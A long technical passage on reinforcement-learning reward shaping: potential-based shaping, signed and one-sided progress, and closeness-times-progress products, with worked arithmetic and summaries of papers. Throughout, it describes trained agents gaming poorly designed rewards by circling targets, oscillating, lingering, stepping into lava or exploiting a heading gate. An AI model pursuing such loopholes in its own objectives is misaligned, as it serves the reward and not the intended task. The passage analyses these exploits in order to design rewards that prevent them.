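[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every potential after it, so after T steps only the two ends are left:

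γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(s₀).

If the path goes on forever, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the first term vanishes, as long as the potential does not grow too fast. Distance meets this condition because the vehicle can add at most a metre per step while γᵀ shrinks exponentially. If the episode ends, the designer removes the first term by setting the potential of the final state to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so their ranking stays the same.

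The potential can be a model's output instead of a formula. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses a vision model this way and adds the shaping to a plain reward for success. The paper's warning that the guarantee does not apply, because the model's input covers only part of the state, seems too pessimistic. The shaping terms cancel as long as each moment has the same potential when the agent arrives as when it leaves, whatever that potential is computed from. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses the same argument for agents that observe only their surroundings.

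### Circling at ten metres

Suppose the vehicle circles the target at a constant distance of 10 metres, with Φ = −d and γ = 0.99. It earns a shaping reward of 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1 at each step. If it circles forever, the discounted total is 0.1/0.01 = 10.

If the vehicle instead drives straight to the target at a metre per step, it receives 1.09 on the first step, 1.08 on the second, and so on down to 1 on the last. The discounted total is also exactly 10. Driving away forever gives the same total. The first step away has a reward of −0.89, but the reward rises with distance and becomes positive beyond 99 metres.

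Shaping adds 10 to the return of every path, so only the task reward affects which path is better. With a reward of 1 for arriving, the direct path has a return of 10.91 and circling has a return of 10. Any positive reward for arriving would make the direct path better, whereas the proximity reward required one of about 67 and one-sided progress required at least 49.

### Leaving out the γ

Plain signed progress, d − d′, does not cancel completely. Each later distance enters the sum twice, with a minus sign when the vehicle arrives there and with a plus sign one step later, when it leaves. By then discounting has shrunk the plus term slightly, so a small negative remainder is left. If d₀ is the starting distance and d₁, d₂, … are the distances after each step, the return is

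d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

The second bracket is the total penalty the vehicle would receive if its reward were negative distance. Signed progress is therefore a negative-distance reward at one hundredth of the weight, plus a constant.

| Path from 10 metres | Potential-based, d − γd′ | Signed progress, d − d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target | 10 | 9.6 |
| Back and forth between 10 m and 9 m | 10 | 0.5 |
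| Circling at 10 m | 10 | 0 |
| Driving away forever | 10 | −100 |

This bias mostly helps when a vehicle should reach a target, since it favours arriving even without a bonus. Signed progress also avoids the worst problem with negative distance, which is that the vehicle can escape further penalties by hitting a wall. With signed progress, ending the episode in a crash gives the same return as parking at the crash site forever.

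But the bias can change which route is best. Suppose one route around a building takes 30 steps, averaging 12 metres from the target, and another takes 32 steps, averaging 7 metres. An arrival reward of 1 makes the shorter route better by about 0.015, but signed progress makes the longer one better by about 1.2, so the vehicle takes the longer route. The arrival reward would have to be about 80 or more for the shorter route to win. With γ included, the shorter route wins whatever the size of the arrival reward.

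Designers often drop the γ without comment. *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026), in which a simulated infant learns to roll over, calls its shaping potential-based, but its formula is 100 times the plain increase in a progress score, minus a penalty for effort. The omission is probably harmless there, because a completed roll earns a reward of 500 and the score rises by less than 1. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which trains real robot arms, also starts from plain increases in progress, but then adopts the discounted form to keep the best policy the same as under the reward for success.

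### In what sense no other form is safe

If an added reward is not a potential difference, then some two endless paths from the same state earn different totals from it. We can design a task in which the agent must choose between these paths, and the one with the lower added total earns more task reward, but by less than the gap between the added totals. The agent then picks the wrong path. The two routes around the building are an example.

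The 1999 proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any state might follow any other. Real designers know more, for instance that a vehicle can't teleport. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proved that potential differences remain the only safe addition even if the designer knows which moves are possible, provided the agent may be able to choose between them. This covers a grid in which only the positions of the walls are unknown.

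If the designer knows the environment completely, there is more freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in one given task, and it is larger. The robot arm with one-sided progress in its reward is a practical case. Its reward is not potential-based, but with its step length and weights, swinging loses reward everywhere. The theorem doesn't condemn such a reward. It means that the designer has to check the arithmetic again whenever the task, the step length or the weights change. (Some rewards are potential differences without looking like it, including certain products of closeness and progress.)

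### A wrong task reward stays wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the task reward, even if that policy is circling. Under the proximity reward, parking one metre from the target earned 50 and arriving earned about 10. Shaping with Φ = −d adds 1 to each, so the vehicle still parks. Similarly, adding shaping to the score in CoastRunners would leave the boat circling in its lagoon.

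A designer therefore has to use shaping in place of the faulty distance reward, not in addition to it.

### The potential at the end of an episode

The proof holds only if the potential is zero where an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where it isn't. An agent in a state with potential 0 can move to either of two final states. The first gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second gives no task reward but has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

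Grześ earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final step. This does not work, because the states just before the end can have the same lopsided potentials. Setting the final potential to zero works because the shaping reward on the last step then cancels what the agent has accumulated from shaping along the way.

Papers disagree about what the potential should be when an episode ends at a time limit. Grześ requires a zero potential wherever an episode stops, and so do Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the potential unchanged when time runs out. The right choice depends on how the learner treats the cut-off. If it counts future rewards as zero, the potential must be zero too. If it adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, that estimate already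 accounts for the potential, so setting the potential to zero would introduce an error.

Müller and Kudenko demonstrated this danger in an experiment where an agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid, with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 250 steps. They had lowered all potentials by about 20 to suit the learner's starting estimates, but the potential was zero wherever an episode stopped, so the agent received a large positive reward when it ran out of time. In some runs, the agent got stuck oscillating into the square where an earlier episode had timed out, far from the goal, although the shaping reward was supposed to prevent such behavior.

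### Shaping as a first guess

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, called a *Q-value*, of the return the agent will get from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping such a learner has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to its starting Q-values and leaving the rewards unchanged.

The proof compares two learners with the same experiences. After each step, a learner corrects its Q-value by a fraction of an error:

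reward + γ × (best Q-value in the next state) − (current Q-value).

The learner with shaping gets γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as part of the reward. The other gets the same amount through its Q-values, because the next state's Q-values include Φ(s′) and the current Q-value includes Φ(s). Their errors are equal, so they make identical corrections at every step. They also behave identically, because Φ(s) raises all the Q-values in a state equally and most methods of choosing an action depend only on the differences between them.

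So the potential is an initial guess at each state's value, which the learner gradually corrects. The best guess is the true value. In a grid world where every step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues approximated the true value as minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8. A bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that if the starting Q-values are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

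Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't suit the initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko used the true value of each state as the potential on their grid, where only the goal gave a reward. The agent learned quickly when all Q-values started at 0, but it did not settle on a good policy within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or at −1.

Adding a constant to the potential doesn't change the best policy, but it can affect whether the agent learns. In Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Müller and Kudenko found that shifts that raised the reward for ordinary steps left performance close to zero. The rule about final states may explain this. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to the reward for every ordinary step means lowering the potential of every non-final state by 100, so the agent gets about 100 at once when it drops the pole. The later rewards it gives up offset this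 gain, but the agent can't take them into account until it has learned about them.

The discounted form can also reward small moves away from the target. With Φ = −d, a retreat earns a positive reward if it is shorter than about 1% of the distance. A robot that makes a hundred decisions per second and moves at one metre per second travels a centimetre per step, so it gets a positive reward for backing away whenever it is more than about a metre from the target. Approaching still earns more, but a learner that has only tried retreating may take a while to learn this.

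### A running humanoid

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used grid worlds and other small problems. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested it on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at commanded speeds, with the agent controlling ten leg joints. They compared three rewards. The baseline covered speed, turning, smoothness and falls. The second added direct rewards at every step for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. The third used the same three scores as potentials. They trained ten agents with each reward and judged them all by the baseline reward.

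All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and finished with slightly higher performance. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone. It also distorted the behaviour less. With direct shaping the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the rewarded height, while with potentials it ran at 0.639.

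Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With potential-based shaping, the robot's behavior barely changed. With heavily weighted direct shaping, the robot ran less well in order to collect posture rewards, especially the one for staying upright, because running involves a lot of leaning. They conclude that the main advantage of potentials is easier tuning, not faster learning.

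However, the experiments used γ = 1 in the shaping term, because the discounted form made learning unstable, and γ = 0.99 for training. The shaping term is therefore plain progress in posture. Leaving aside falls, its return equals that of direct shaping at one hundredth of the weight, minus a constant, by the same algebra as for signed progress. The normal potential weights were all 1, equivalent to direct weights of 0.01. Even at ten times normal, they were equivalent to only 0.1, whereas the lowest direct weights in the comparison were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Part of the robustness may therefore come from such weak shaping. A comparison with direct rewards weighted at about 0.01 would have been useful.

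Later work on walking robots has had mixed results. *MAPL* (2026), a method that learns rewards from preferences, benefited from potential differences on four locomotion tasks. Adding them to two competing methods often made learning stall early or become unstable. The paper suggests that the rewards in those methods may have been poorly structured to begin with.

### Lava, walls and loops

Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran the most direct recent test of the circling problem. Their agent crosses a nine-by-nine grid to a goal in the opposite corner and sees only the squares around it. In one task, a wall with a single opening blocks the way. In the other, the barrier is lava, and touching it ends the episode. They registered their comparisons in advance and used PPO, a common learning algorithm, to train 160 agents, ten for each combination of task, view and reward.

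One of their rewards was one-sided progress, computed from the straight-line distance. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned either task, and in nearly every test episode they moved in loops. Under this reward, moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever yields up to about 2.0, roughly as much as a trip to the goal. When the same distance was used as a potential, all ten agents learned the wall task and seven of ten learned the lava task.

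The table gives the results for the lava task, with a view of seven by seven squares.

| Added reward | Average success rate during training | Agents that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| One-sided progress | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 45% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest path | 84% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |

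The straight-line potential removed the incentive to loop, but the agents learned no faster with it than with no shaping. The potential based on the shortest path around the lava helped because it led the agent to the opening. The improvement over no shaping was barely significant here, but clearer when the agent had a five-by-five view.

The deaths in lava come from the rule about final states. The potential is negative everywhere on the way to the goal and zero in the lava, so stepping into the lava halfway there earns about 0.5 in shaping, while a step towards the goal earns at most 0.12. Dying is never the best policy, because the total shaping over the episode is the same either way and the agent loses the reward for arriving, but an agent early in training hasn't learned that yet.

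Loops also appeared without a faulty reward. With the smaller view, three of the ten agents trained on the wall task with the shortest-path potential never learned and went in loops, while all ten without shaping succeeded. In the failed runs, the total undiscounted reward was about 2.6 for episodes that ran out of time and about 2.1 for those that reached the goal, because the agent gets a small positive reward for every step it spends away from the goal. Two of ten agents still got stuck when Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that lingering reduced the agent's reward, so this incentive doesn't seem to be the full explanation. They suspect that an agent with so small a view can't estimate its return well once the rewards depend on its position on the whole map, or that the automatic rescaling of rewards during training interferes, but they tested neither explanation.

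## Multiplying closeness by progress: what changes and what does not

A designer whose agent hovers beside its target may want to keep the proximity reward, which at least brought the agent close, but pay it only while the agent is approaching. One way to do this is to multiply:

reward = g(d) × progress factor

Here g(d) is a positive number that is larger near the target, such as 1/(1 + d). The progress factor, or *multiplicative progress term*, measures motion towards the target.

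This fix appears in individual reward functions, usually in a line or two and for varying reasons, and has no founding paper. The street-navigation agent in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* is the closest match in motive. It received the proximity reward only when its distance to the goal was falling. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Environment for Particle Robot Navigation and Object Manipulation* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses the most similar formula. It trains a cluster of disc-shaped robots and, near the goal, multiplies the distance the cluster moved in the right direction by a number that grows as the cluster gets closer. The purpose was to help training converge during the final approach, and the paper doesn't mention circling.

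### Why adding progress is not enough

Suppose the designer adds the two terms instead, so the vehicle on the plane receives 1/(1 + d) plus its closing speed. On a circle of radius 2 metres centred on the target, the closing speed is zero, but the vehicle still receives 0.33 per step. With γ = 0.99, circling forever gives a discounted return of 33.

Giving the closing speed more weight doesn't help. The vehicle can drive to the edge of the half-metre radius, collecting nearly all the progress reward on the way, and then orbit there, earning 0.67 per step. The arrival bonus has to be about 67, as it did without the progress term.

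When closeness is multiplied by progress, an orbit centred on the target earns 1/(1 + d) × 0 = 0 at any radius, so even a small arrival bonus makes arriving better than orbiting. Unity's *Learning Environment Examples* explains, for a simulated creature called Crawler that has to move in a given direction, that multiplying rewards encourages the agent to maximise all of them instead of the easiest one. The easiest reward for an orbiting vehicle is closeness, which it can keep without making any progress.

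Whether other loops still pay depends on how the progress factor treats retreat and speed.

### Signed closing speed

Let v be the closing speed, which is negative when the vehicle retreats. In a short time dt, the distance falls by v dt and the vehicle earns g(d) × v dt. This is the area of a thin strip under the curve of g, with width v dt and height g(d). An approach from 5 metres to 4 metres therefore earns the area under g between 4 and 5, and a retreat from 4 to 5 loses the same amount. Speed doesn't change the total, because a slower vehicle earns less per second for proportionally longer.

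If G(d) is the area under g from 0 to d, the reward is the rate at which G decreases, or equivalently the rate of change of the potential Φ = −G(d). Every loop ends at the distance where it started, so the changes in Φ cancel and the total reward without discounting is exactly zero.

For g = 1/(1 + d), G is the natural logarithm of 1 + d. Driving from 20 metres to 19 earns 0.05, driving from 1.5 metres to 0.5 earns 0.51, and driving all the way from 20 metres to the centre of the target earns 3.04. Under plain signed progress, each metre towards the target earns 1.

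Discounting changes this in the way it changed plain signed progress, with G in place of the distance. If the distances are d₀, d₁, d₂, … and the reward at each step is the fall in G, the return is

G(d₀) − (1 − γ)(G(d₁) + γG(d₂) + γ²G(d₃) + …).

From 10 metres with γ = 0.99, driving straight to the target returns 2.25, swinging between 10 and 9 metres returns 0.05, and circling returns 0. A loop can return a little because the penalty for retreating comes after the reward for approaching and is discounted more, but no path can return more than G(d₀).

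This version does stop circling, but so does plain signed progress, where g is always 1. Both work because they penalise retreat. Multiplying by closeness only moves more of the reward towards the end of the trip.

Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use the constant version in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, where a search-and-rescue robot looks for victims in an unfamiliar building. The robot receives a reward equal to its speed times the cosine of the angle between its heading and the direction of the nearest promising target. If it reverses towards the target, the speed and the cosine are both negative, so the reward is correctly positive because the robot is getting closer. A separate heading penalty discourages it from travelling backwards.

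### Errors from moving in steps

The cancellation is exact for continuous motion. A simulator moves the vehicle in steps, and then the details of the formula matter.

If the designer multiplies the fall in distance by g at the new position, a one-metre step from 2 metres to 1 earns 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, while the step back loses only 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. Each swing in and back gains 0.17. With γ = 0.99, swinging forever returns 8.5, while driving to the target returns 1.5 plus the bonus, so the bonus has to be above 7 to make driving there the better choice.

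A different error arises if the designer computes closing speed from the direction to the target at the start of the step. A vehicle that follows a circle of radius R around the target in straight steps of length s moves slightly inside the circle during each step and returns to it by the end. The formula counts the inward motion but not the outward motion, so every step adds s²/(2R) of progress. For one-metre steps on a circle of radius 2 metres, that is 0.25 metres per step, although the vehicle gets no closer. Multiplying this progress by a closeness of 0.33 makes the centred orbit worth 8.3.

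Shen and colleagues' formula has both features. Both errors shrink with the step length, so they may have been negligible for slow-moving robots. The experiment can't show whether they were, because the training hardly worked. After 10 million training steps, the cluster moved less than one unit in the right direction in eight of nine navigation tests. It travelled about as far in total as it did under a handwritten policy, but mostly in the wrong direction. Shen and colleagues suggest that random exploration rarely finds a useful combination of expansions and contractions for so many robots at once.

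Designers can avoid both errors by using the difference G(d) − G(d′) directly as the reward. *ZeroVLN* (2026) does this for an agent that follows navigation instructions, rewarding the increase in a bounded closeness score and adding a one-time reward when the agent first enters the goal region. A simpler option is to multiply the true fall in distance by g at the old position. Compared with G(d) − G(d′), this rewards every approach slightly less and penalizes every retreat slightly more, so no loop can earn a positive total reward.

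### Closing speed cut off at zero

Many designers don't want to penalise detours, which is also why Hao used one-sided progress on the robot arm. If they replace negative closing speeds with zero, a vehicle still earns nothing by moving in a circle centred on the target. But it keeps the reward from each approach when it moves away, so it can earn that reward again by coming back.

On a circle of radius 2 metres centred 5 metres from the target, the distance to the target varies between 3 and 7 metres, so each lap earns the area under g between those distances, which is ln(8/4), or 0.69. A vehicle that can reverse earns more by driving back and forth near the target. If it moves between 1.5 metres from the target and the edge of the half-metre radius, it earns 0.51 every second step, and the bonus has to be about 25 to make arriving worthwhile.

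Under plain one-sided progress, a swing earns the same anywhere on the plane, but with the closeness factor, a short swing at the edge of the target earns about 14 times as much as one 20 metres away. A designer who multiplies closeness by progress to stop an agent from hovering near the target may therefore find it swinging there instead.

Mari, Nawaf and Drap (2025) use a version of this reward in *Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*. Their underwater robot has to cross a rectangular area with about ten obstacles. Whenever it has advanced since the last step, it receives a reward proportional to how far along the area it is. Otherwise, it receives neither a reward nor a penalty. The size of the advance doesn't matter, so the progress factor is 1 or 0. The robot also receives a bonus for passing each of three milestones, and the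 published formula doesn't limit how often it can collect each bonus.

In theory, this robot could circle near the exit and collect close to the maximum reward on about half of its steps, but it apparently didn't. Of 100 test episodes, 55 ended at the exit, 17 in a collision and 28 outside the area, so none was an endless loop. The discount factor probably helped, because with γ = 0.95, rewards more than about 20 steps ahead count for little. If we ignore the milestones, an exit bonus of roughly ten times the largest progress reward is then enough to make exiting better than circling. The robot also moves at constant speed and turns at most 45 degrees per step, so it can't swing back and forth on the spot.

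One of two common ways to keep the cut-off without the loops is to reward only a new closest distance to the current goal. *GLST* (2026) does this to train a robot to visit a series of goals. After a retreat, the robot earns nothing until it passes its previous best, so its total progress reward can't exceed its starting distance times a constant. The reward depends on the robot's history as well as its position, so the learner needs the best distance so far to predict rewards accurately.

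The other way is to penalize every step. In *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (2023), an agent receives between 0.03 and 0.1 for a step that brings it closer, depending on its direction. Every step also subtracts 0.1 plus an amount proportional to the distance. Even a perfect approach therefore yields no more than zero, and a loop can only lose reward. As with any negative reward, the designer must then make sure the agent can't avoid the penalty by failing early.

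### Direction without speed

Some designers use only the direction of motion, measured by the cosine of the angle between the agent's velocity and the direction to the target. The cosine is 1 for a straight approach, 0 for sideways motion and −1 for a straight retreat. Unlike signed closing speed, the cosine ignores how fast the agent moves, so the reward depends on how long the agent spends approaching rather than how much closer it gets.

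Suppose g = 1 and the vehicle gains one point per second while approaching the target and loses one point per second while retreating. If it approaches by 1 metre at 0.5 metres per second, it takes two seconds and gains 2 points. If it then retreats the same distance at 2 metres per second, it takes half a second and loses 0.5 points. It is back where it started with a net gain of 1.5 points, and it can repeat this indefinitely.

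A vehicle can also collect reward without retreating. One metre from the target, with g = 1/(1 + d), it can move forward a millimetre at a time and receive 0.5 at each step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 50, the same as for parking there under the proximity reward. For an agent that can move slowly enough, the direction-only product is therefore a proximity reward, and preventing loitering requires the same arrival bonus of about 67.

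If the reward uses the direction the agent is facing instead of the direction it is moving, the agent can earn it while standing still. *Sight Over Site* (2025) describes an inspection robot that was rewarded for facing its target and for getting closer to the best inspection point. The robot stood still, facing the target, and collected the first reward. The paper scales down the facing reward when it is positive so that it doesn't dominate the others.

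*From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) gives a navigation robot a small reward term containing the cosine divided by the distance, which is closeness times direction. As printed, the term is 1 minus this product, so it would be largest when the robot moves directly away from the goal. The paper says the term encourages alignment with the goal, so the sign is presumably a mistake. The robot also receives a proximity reward, so both terms reward lingering near the goal, but reaching it earns 2,000 and ends the episode. If γ were 0.99, this bonus would outweigh any lingering worth less than 20 per step.

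The table compares the sum with the three products on three paths that never reach the target, for g = 1/(1 + d) and no discounting. The vehicle drives both circles at 1 metre per second. In the swing, it moves back and forth between 2 metres and 1 metre from the target, inwards at 0.5 metres per second and outwards at 2 metres per second.

| Average reward per second | Circle of radius 2 m centred on the target | Same circle centred 5 m away | Slow in, fast out |
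|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: g + signed closing speed | +0.33 | +0.17 | +0.41 |
| g × signed closing speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g × closing speed cut off at zero | 0 | +0.06 | +0.16 |
| g × cosine of direction | 0 | 0 | +0.24 |

If a designer tests the new reward only on the orbit that caused the original problem, every product of closeness and progress will be zero, and the designer may conclude that they all work.

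### Closeness to one thing, progress in another

Signed closing speed is safe because g depends on the same distance whose change it multiplies. If progress is measured in some other quantity, the product may no longer be the rate of change of any potential, even when the designer penalises every retreat.

*OVRL-V2* criticises an image-navigation reward that multiplies progress in viewing angle by a closeness factor, which is 1 within one metre of the goal and 0 beyond it. Agents exploited this reward by turning away from the goal outside the one-metre range, where doing so was not penalised. A smoother factor would reduce the gain from this exploit but not remove it. With 1/(1 + d), an agent that turns towards the goal at 1 metre and away from it at 3 metres still earns a net reward of a quarter of the angle turned each way on every round trip.

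The paper's fix builds the gate into the angle. Outside the one-metre zone, the agent's angle counts as a full half-turn, whichever way it faces, and the reward is the decrease in this adjusted angle. An agent that enters the zone facing the goal therefore receives a reward equal to the whole half-turn at once, and loses it if it leaves.

With the largest network, the success rate rose from 76.5% to 82.0%, and a score that also accounts for path length rose from 44.1 to 58.7. These figures may understate the benefit, because the paper reports each agent at its most successful checkpoint, and the agent with the old reward began exploiting it only after about 300 million of the 500 million training steps. With a smaller network, the success rate barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.9%, though the path score improved from 27.9 to 33.5. The paper suggests that earlier researchers missed the loophole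 because it becomes apparent only at a large enough scale.

Designers can combine closeness with any other quantity inside a potential, as long as they multiply first and take differences afterwards. *Mapping Instructions to Actions in 3D Environments with Visual Goal Prediction* (2018) multiplies by a factor that makes the agent's heading matter less near the goal. *Prepare to Turn* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot to run through a series of goals, instead makes heading matter less when the goal is far away. In both designs, the agent cannot gain reward by turning in one place and turning back in another. *Prepare to Turn* also leaves out of the reward any difference in potential across a change of goal. Otherwise the robot would receive a large penalty for completing a goal, because its error jumps when the next one becomes active.

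A multiplier is also harmless if the agent can't change it. *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) multiplies the distance the robot moves in a commanded direction by a factor that is larger for sideways commands. The robot can't choose its command, so it can't advance under a large multiplier and retreat under a small one.

### The sign trap

All of this assumes that g is positive. Many existing rewards use the negative distance −d instead, and multiplying that by progress reverses the incentive.

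If closeness is −d, where d is the distance to the target, a vehicle that drives from 5 metres to 4 makes progress of 1 and earns −4 × 1 = −4. Driving back earns −5 × −1 = +5. In continuous motion, −d times closing speed is the rate of change of d²/2. The function d²/2 is a valid potential, but it is highest far from the target, so driving from 5 metres out to 10 earns (10² − 5²)/2 = 37.5.

Setting negative closing speeds to zero doesn't fix this. The vehicle is then penalized for approaching and gets zero reward for anything else, so its best policy is never to approach. If the multiplier uses only the direction of motion, toward or away from the target, retreating earns a reward that grows with distance.

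A designer can avoid this problem by replacing the penalty with a positive measure of closeness, such as 1/(1 + d). Subtracting the distance from a constant, as in 20 − d, also works, but only within 20 metres of the target. Beyond that, the closeness is negative, and the vehicle again earns reward by moving away.

The alternative is to keep the penalty and add the direction term. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026) gives a robot arm

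−λd + μ(cos σ − 1),

where σ is the angle between the arm's motion and a recommended direction, and λ and μ are positive weights. The −1 makes the direction term zero for perfect motion and negative for anything else. Neither term can be positive, so the arm can't earn anything by lingering. Adding progress was not enough for the proximity reward because that reward was positive, and here there is nothing positive to collect.

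Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021) tested a similar sum on a simulated racing car in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*. At each step, the car's reward was its speed along a reference line minus a small penalty for its distance from the line. With the line of least curvature as the reference, it completed an empty track in 8.5 seconds, compared with 10.7 seconds for a car whose reward depended only on whether it finished or crashed. With obstacles on the track, it was again faster (8.8 seconds against 11.1) but finished fewer of its laps (94.3% against 99.8%). On a closed circuit, the speed term could keep rewarding the car for driving extra laps, but here each episode ended after one lap.

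### What the product no longer rewards

Multiplying by progress removes the reward for hovering, so a drone whose task is to hold its position at a target earns nothing for doing so. With signed closing speed, the drone loses 0.69 by drifting a metre away and regains it by returning, so staying is better only because of discounting, by about 0.007 per step. The usual remedy is a separate reward for being at the target. This can be a one-time bonus if arriving completes the task. If the agent has to stay, the reward should be given for each step inside the target area, and the episode should not end on arrival.

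*FindView* (2023) rewards accuracy without giving the agent a reason to linger. Its agent looks around a scene for a view that matches a given picture, and decides when to stop. At each step while looking, it receives its signed progress minus 0.01. It receives a closeness reward only once, when it stops, and this reward is largest for an exact match. If it never stops, it receives a penalty.

A reward for progress also discourages an agent from slowing down. In *Prepare to Turn*, the robot sometimes has to brake near one goal before turning towards the next, which reduces its progress per second. With signed progress and a bonus for each goal, it ran fast but fell more often. The paper replaces this reward with a proximity reward plus a lasting credit. With N goals in total, each completed goal adds 1/N to the reward at every later step. A robot that hovers near a goal keeps collecting the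 proximity reward but gives up the credit for the next goal at every step. Moving on is better as long as the credit exceeds the proximity reward the robot loses when its target switches to a more distant goal.

Detours are also a problem. A vehicle driving round an obstacle at a constant distance from the target gets no reward, and near the target the closeness factor makes the relative penalty for backing away larger than under plain signed progress. A vehicle that starts 20 metres away and retreats from 1 metre to 3 to get round a wall loses 23% of the reward available for the whole trip, compared with 10% without the factor.

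Setting negative closing speeds to zero removes the penalty for moving away, but it also lets the agent earn reward by circling again. A better remedy is to change how the reward measures distance. *ZeroVLN* uses the length of a path the agent can actually travel, so walking around a wall counts as progress even when the straight-line distance rises. Measuring that path requires a map during training, but the agent doesn't need to see it. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* instead compares the arm's motion with a direction that accounts for nearby obstacles.

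Finally, a product gives a weak learning signal when either factor is close to zero. An untrained vehicle that jitters on the spot earns almost nothing, however close it is to the target, and a distant vehicle earns little even for a perfect approach. If g is e^(−d), driving from 20 metres to 19 earns about four billionths of a point, so the reward is sparse in practice. A sum would still reward improvement in one term while the other was poor.

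The usual remedy is to give g a minimum value, for instance by using 0.1 + 1/(1 + d). The 0.1 adds a tenth of the plain signed progress to the reward, which gives the vehicle a useful signal at any distance. Over a loop, this added term sums to zero. Shen and colleagues' formula also has a minimum, because its multiplier is 1 beyond a threshold distance.

Within the threshold, their multiplier is proportional to 1/d, so every halving of the distance earns the same reward, whether from 2 metres to 1 or from 2 millimetres to 1. The multiplier also has no upper limit. If the episode doesn't end at some fixed radius, position errors of a few millimetres can produce larger rewards and penalties than most of the journey. A multiplier of 1/(1 + d) never exceeds 1.

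## Products of reward terms in working systems

Many working reward functions multiply their terms. Few were designed to stop an agent from circling its target, but they show what designers gain by multiplying and what can go wrong.

### A robot told which way to drive

Isaac Lab's *Exploring the RL problem*, part of a tutorial for NVIDIA's robot-training software, tries a sum, a product and a modified product of reward terms on the same robot, a small wheeled Jetbot. The robot has to drive at full speed in a given direction, with no target point to reach.

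The first reward is the sum v + cos θ, where v is the robot's speed in the direction it faces, negative in reverse, and θ is the angle between that direction and the commanded one. The robots did poorly with this reward, partly because of the sum and partly because the agent observed its velocity and the command but not its heading, so it could not determine which way a stationary robot was facing. When the tutorial replaced these observations with forward speed and two numbers describing the angle to the command, the robots improved but still only inched forward.

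The best policy under this sum is the intended one, since driving at full speed in the commanded direction maximises both terms. But a robot can get a good part of the reward without doing the task. If it turns to face the commanded direction and stops, it receives 1 at every step, which is most of the available reward if its top speed is well below one metre per second.

The tutorial compares adding terms to a logical OR and multiplying them to a logical AND, then switches to the product, v cos θ. The robots learned faster, but when the command pointed behind them, they drove there in reverse, because v and cos θ were both negative and their product gave a positive reward. The tutorial calls this a degenerate solution but says it may be acceptable.

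The reward measures progress correctly. A wheeled robot that doesn't skid moves only along the line of its nose, so v cos θ is exactly its speed in the commanded direction. A robot that reverses in that direction at one metre per second makes as much progress as one that drives forward. The designer also wanted the robot to face where it was going, but the reward didn't include that. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), by contrast, accept running backwards or sideways as a solution for the running humanoid in *DeepMind Control Suite*, a collection of simulated control tasks.

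The tutorial's third reward is v × e^(cos θ). With it, the robots turned round and drove forward. The exponential is always positive, so the reward has the same sign as v, and reversing always loses reward. The table compares the three versions at one metre per second.

| Motion | v + cos θ | v cos θ | v × e^(cos θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, in the commanded direction | +2 | +1 | +2.72 |
| In reverse, in the commanded direction | −2 | +1 | −0.37 |
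| Forward, directly away from it | 0 | −1 | +0.37 |
| Forward in a steady circle (average) | +1 | 0 | +1.27 |
| Standing still, facing the command | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The exponential version gives the robot a little reward even for driving directly away, and driving in a steady circle earns about 47% as much as driving straight. This is harmless in the tutorial because there is no arrival for the robot to delay and driving straight always earns the most.

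The formula would cause problems if a designer reused it with the command pointing at a target. A vehicle orbiting the target moves at right angles to the command, so cos θ is 0 and it earns 1 per metre. At one metre per step with γ = 0.99, orbiting forever has a discounted return of 100, and the arrival bonus would have to be about 97 to match that. Driving away and back would earn even more, about 1.54 per metre if turning round took no time.

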